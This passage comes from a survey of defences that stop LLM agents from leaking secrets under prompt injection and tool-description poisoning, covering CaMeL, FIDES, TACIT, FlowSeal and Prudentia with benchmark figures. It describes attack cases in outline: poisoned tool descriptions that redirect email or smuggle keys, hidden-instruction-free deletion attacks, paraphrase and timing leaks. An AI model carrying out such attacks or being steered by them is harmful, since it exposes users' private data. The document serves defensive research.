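Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none that Costa and colleagues counted as real succeeded against either. But the researchers marked as untrusted exactly the data fields where the benchmark places attacks. The test therefore shows that FIDES enforces the labels it is given, but provides little evidence about whether anyone could supply the right labels in an ordinary office. The evaluation also hid values only when they were untrusted, never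 because they were secret, so it didn't measure how much work an agent can do while a private file stays hidden from it.

More precise tracking might recover some of the lost usefulness. Labels tend to spread from one value to the next, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that every piece of data may eventually carry every label, which makes the labels useless. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a call and keeps only their labels. On an agent running Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. That trade-off may be acceptable for restaurant preferences, but not for private keys, where a single miss gives away the account.

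### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, has a model write the whole plan before it reads any outside data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design and use the example of an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
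2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the messages from the channel.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, picks out Bob's address.
4. The interpreter stores the address together with a record of its sources and its permitted readers.
5. Before the message goes out, a policy written in ordinary Python examines the tool, the arguments and their records, and allows or refuses the call.

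The last step is necessary because a stranger could have posted a false address in the channel, and a correct plan would then use the wrong recipient. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), researchers removed this step by switching off CaMeL's policies, and 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

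Estimates of the share of tasks CaMeL can complete vary widely. In its own evaluation, it completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of the tasks in each AgentDojo setting with OpenAI's o4-mini. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

Documentation may explain part of such differences. The privileged model has to write code that processes a tool's output before the tool has returned any, so it needs the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's tool descriptions omit these formats, and that CaMeL needed them added to do reasonably well. MCP lets a tool's author declare an output schema but doesn't require it.

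CaMeL has fairly low overhead because it plans once. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both systems to agents that operate a computer's screen. There, CaMeL added 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens. FIDES added 29.6 times as many, since it sends the full history to the planning model at every step.

### Secrets as a type of value

A compiler can make the same kind of check before any of the agent's code runs. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, built TACIT, a system in which the agent writes Scala 3 programs instead of calling tools directly. When a program reads a file from a protected folder, it gets a value of type `Classified[String]`, a sealed wrapper around the text, instead of ordinary text.

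The agent can process the contents only with functions that the compiler has found to be pure, meaning they can't write files, use the network or affect anything else outside themselves. The result stays sealed. If the agent prints it, the user sees the real text and the model receives a row of asterisks. In the addition example, `note` takes a plain string, so a program that passed it the sealed file wouldn't compile. To summarise a classified document, the agent passes it to a separate model that the user trusts, such as one on the user's own machine, and gets back a sealed summary.

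Odersky and colleagues paired 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injection attacks and added 11 malicious requests that openly asked for secrets or used a false pretext. With the wrapper, no secret reached the agent's output in any of the 131 trials with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or MiniMax M2.5. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 of the 11 malicious requests, and MiniMax in 8 of the 11 and in 3 of the injection trials. The wrapper didn't make the agents less useful on these tasks. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the user tasks with the wrapper. Without it, Sonnet completed 83.3%, partly because it sometimes stopped to warn the user when it noticed an injection.

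The same study ran TACIT on AgentDojo and compared it with CaMeL's published figures for task completion:

| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| o4-mini | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

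Each system let through at most one of 963 attacks per model. Odersky and colleagues call the completion rates comparable, but that overstates TACIT's result on o4-mini, where it trails by more than 28 points in the workspace setting. CaMeL's travel result on Gemini is so low that it probably reflects some specific failure rather than how much the method generally reduces task completion.

TACIT's guarantee covers only what its compiler can check. If the agent may start an outside program, the compiler can't check what that program does with the network. An agent could also leak a bit of information through timing, by taking longer when a classified value has a certain property. Someone also has to write a Scala interface for each set of tools, and the one for an airline's customer service took a few hundred lines.

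### An interceptor for ordinary agents

FIDES, CaMeL and TACIT all change how the agent works. FlowSeal, which Shim, Karim and colleagues present in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), leaves the agent mostly unchanged and puts a program between the agent and its tools.

The owner's sensitive records are stored in advance, each labelled with its owner and permitted recipients. The interceptor notes which of these records the agent reads. When the agent tries to write or share something, the interceptor checks the destination. It allows the call if the owner trusts the recipient and stops it if the recipient is on a blocklist. For an unknown recipient, it sends the protected records and the proposed text to a separate language model, which answers only "safe" or "blocked". This second model isn't given the conversation, so the people talking to the agent can't argue with it.

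Shim and colleagues wanted to stop attackers who use no hidden instructions. In one of their attacks, an outsider shares a page of true and false claims about someone's health and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing secret, but the claims it leaves on the page are the true ones. This attack exposed 75.6% of the sensitive items when the agent had a carefully written privacy prompt, and 2.3% with FlowSeal. Exposure from another attack, which asked the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, fell from 52.2% to 0.5%. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack exposed 34.7% of the items under an existing defence and none under FlowSeal.

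FlowSeal relies heavily on the second model. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that blocked everything for unknown recipients, the agent completed no tasks. A rule that allowed everything raised the share of leaked items in the shared-document attack to 24.9%. FlowSeal's proof that no protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient assumes that this model never wrongly answers "safe". Paraphrase is its main weakness, and Shim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also split a fact across several harmless-looking messages.

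Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of tasks that needed no sensitive data, close to the 75.9% achieved with the best prompt-based defence. They did much worse when sharing data was appropriate. In a test where the owner agreed to any request, they delivered the data in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 87% with the other defences, because they asked for permission less often. FlowSeal also made each run about 37% slower.

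Shim and colleagues didn't compare FlowSeal with FIDES, partly because they misread FIDES as leaving enforcement to the language model. In FIDES the model chooses which variables to open, but ordinary code decides whether a call may go ahead.

### When the tool's description is the attack

These systems mostly assume that tool descriptions are honest. Costa and colleagues list them among the trusted parts of the system. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), who extended FIDES, say in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that tool poisoning is out of scope for their work and that CaMeL makes the same assumption. Shim and colleagues also exclude tool poisoning.

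Even under this assumption, the confidentiality rule blocks the note if only the user may read the settings file, regardless of what led the model to write it. But the policy in Kolluri and colleagues' tests allows an outgoing call if *either* the recipients may read the data *or* the decision to call came from trusted text. The second condition exists so that users can deliberately send private data to someone new. A poisoned description counts as trusted text, and the user's own file might too, so this policy would allow the call that passes the note to the addition tool.

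A host could close the gap by always applying the confidentiality rule to tools that outsiders run. It could also label outsiders' tool descriptions as untrusted, but the agent reads them at the start of every session, so whole-context labelling would then prevent the agent from taking any consequential action.

TACIT is better protected because it treats the model itself as a possible attacker. An attacker gains nothing by deceiving the model with a tool description, since the compiler would reject the same program from a model that was hostile from the start. The remaining weak point is the interface through which the agent reaches each tool, which Odersky and colleagues have a person review beforehand.

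Redirected email is harder to stop. In Invariant Labs' second experiment, the user dictated a message and a poisoned tool description changed the recipient. FIDES would treat the user's words as public by default, so its confidentiality rule would let them go to anyone. To prevent this, the host would have to require that the recipient's address come from the user, not just from a "trusted" part of the context.

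### Who assigns the labels

Someone has to decide that the settings file is private and that the addition tool should not receive it. TACIT relies on a list of protected folders. FlowSeal needs a register of sensitive records, which the owner can fill in by hand or a program can derive from contact lists and document permissions. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, though they note that someone may have shared it more widely.

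In MCP, a tool's result can carry notes about its intended audience, its priority and when it last changed, but there is no standard field for who may receive the data. FIDES instead uses wrapper functions to add labels to whatever the tools return. The host has to control those wrappers, because a hostile server would mark its own output as trusted.

When a label is missing, the host must fall back on a default. If unlabelled data counts as public, the protection disappears without any sign. For example, FIDES treats user messages as public by default, so a key that the user pastes into the chat could go to any tool. If unlabelled data counts as secret, the agent soon can't call any outside tools. *APPA* (2026) seeks a compromise by letting developers add labels gradually while still using unlabelled tools.

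People complain when a label is too strict, because it blocks their work, but a label that is too loose causes no complaint until someone discovers the leak. If people correct labels only in response to complaints, the labels will tend to get looser. This is a good reason to set the strictest labels, those for credential files and key stores, centrally and to let nobody relax them for convenience.

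### Asking the user

When software can't determine whether a call is proper, it can prompt a person to decide. That decision is of little use if the dialog hides the key, as Cursor's did in the addition experiment.

A useful confirmation question names the data, its source and its recipient. Most people can quickly answer "Send the contents of your private settings file to the company that runs this calculator?", but "Allow `add`?" gives them almost no information to decide on. Showing the raw value alone isn't enough, because an encoded key looks like any other string of characters. If the host has tracked the data's label through the encoding, the dialog can still show where the text came from. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing labels and origins for this reason, and warn that attackers may try to manipulate the rest of what the dialog displays. They leave the dialog's design to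 future work.

Frequent questions make people careless. Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals an agent running o3-mini needed for the AgentDojo tasks it completed:

| Agent | Approvals | Share of all tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Whole-context labels, asks only if a check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, asks only if a check fails | 18.8 | 50.1% |

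Their own system, Prudentia, tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them, and it completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approval. Needing fewer approvals is probably the best argument for information flow control in everyday use. An agent that already has to ask about every consequential action loses nothing by asking only when a check fails, and each remaining question is more likely to matter. However, the researchers didn't test any people. They assumed that users would approve every proper action and refuse every malicious one, so the figures measure how often users would face a question, not how well they would answer it.

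Prudentia can also prompt the user to vouch for a text once instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user gives one approval instead of ten. The user must read the whole email carefully, though, because vouching for it also approves any instructions hidden in it. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer blanket approval for releasing private data, since whether it is proper to share something depends on the recipient and the occasion. The user must therefore approve each release separately, and the requests can quickly become numerous, as they did with ArguShield.

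The user may also be the wrong person to ask, as with the employee who wants a customer list translated. FlowSeal instead sends its requests to the owner of the data, which is slower, but the owner is the person entitled to answer them.
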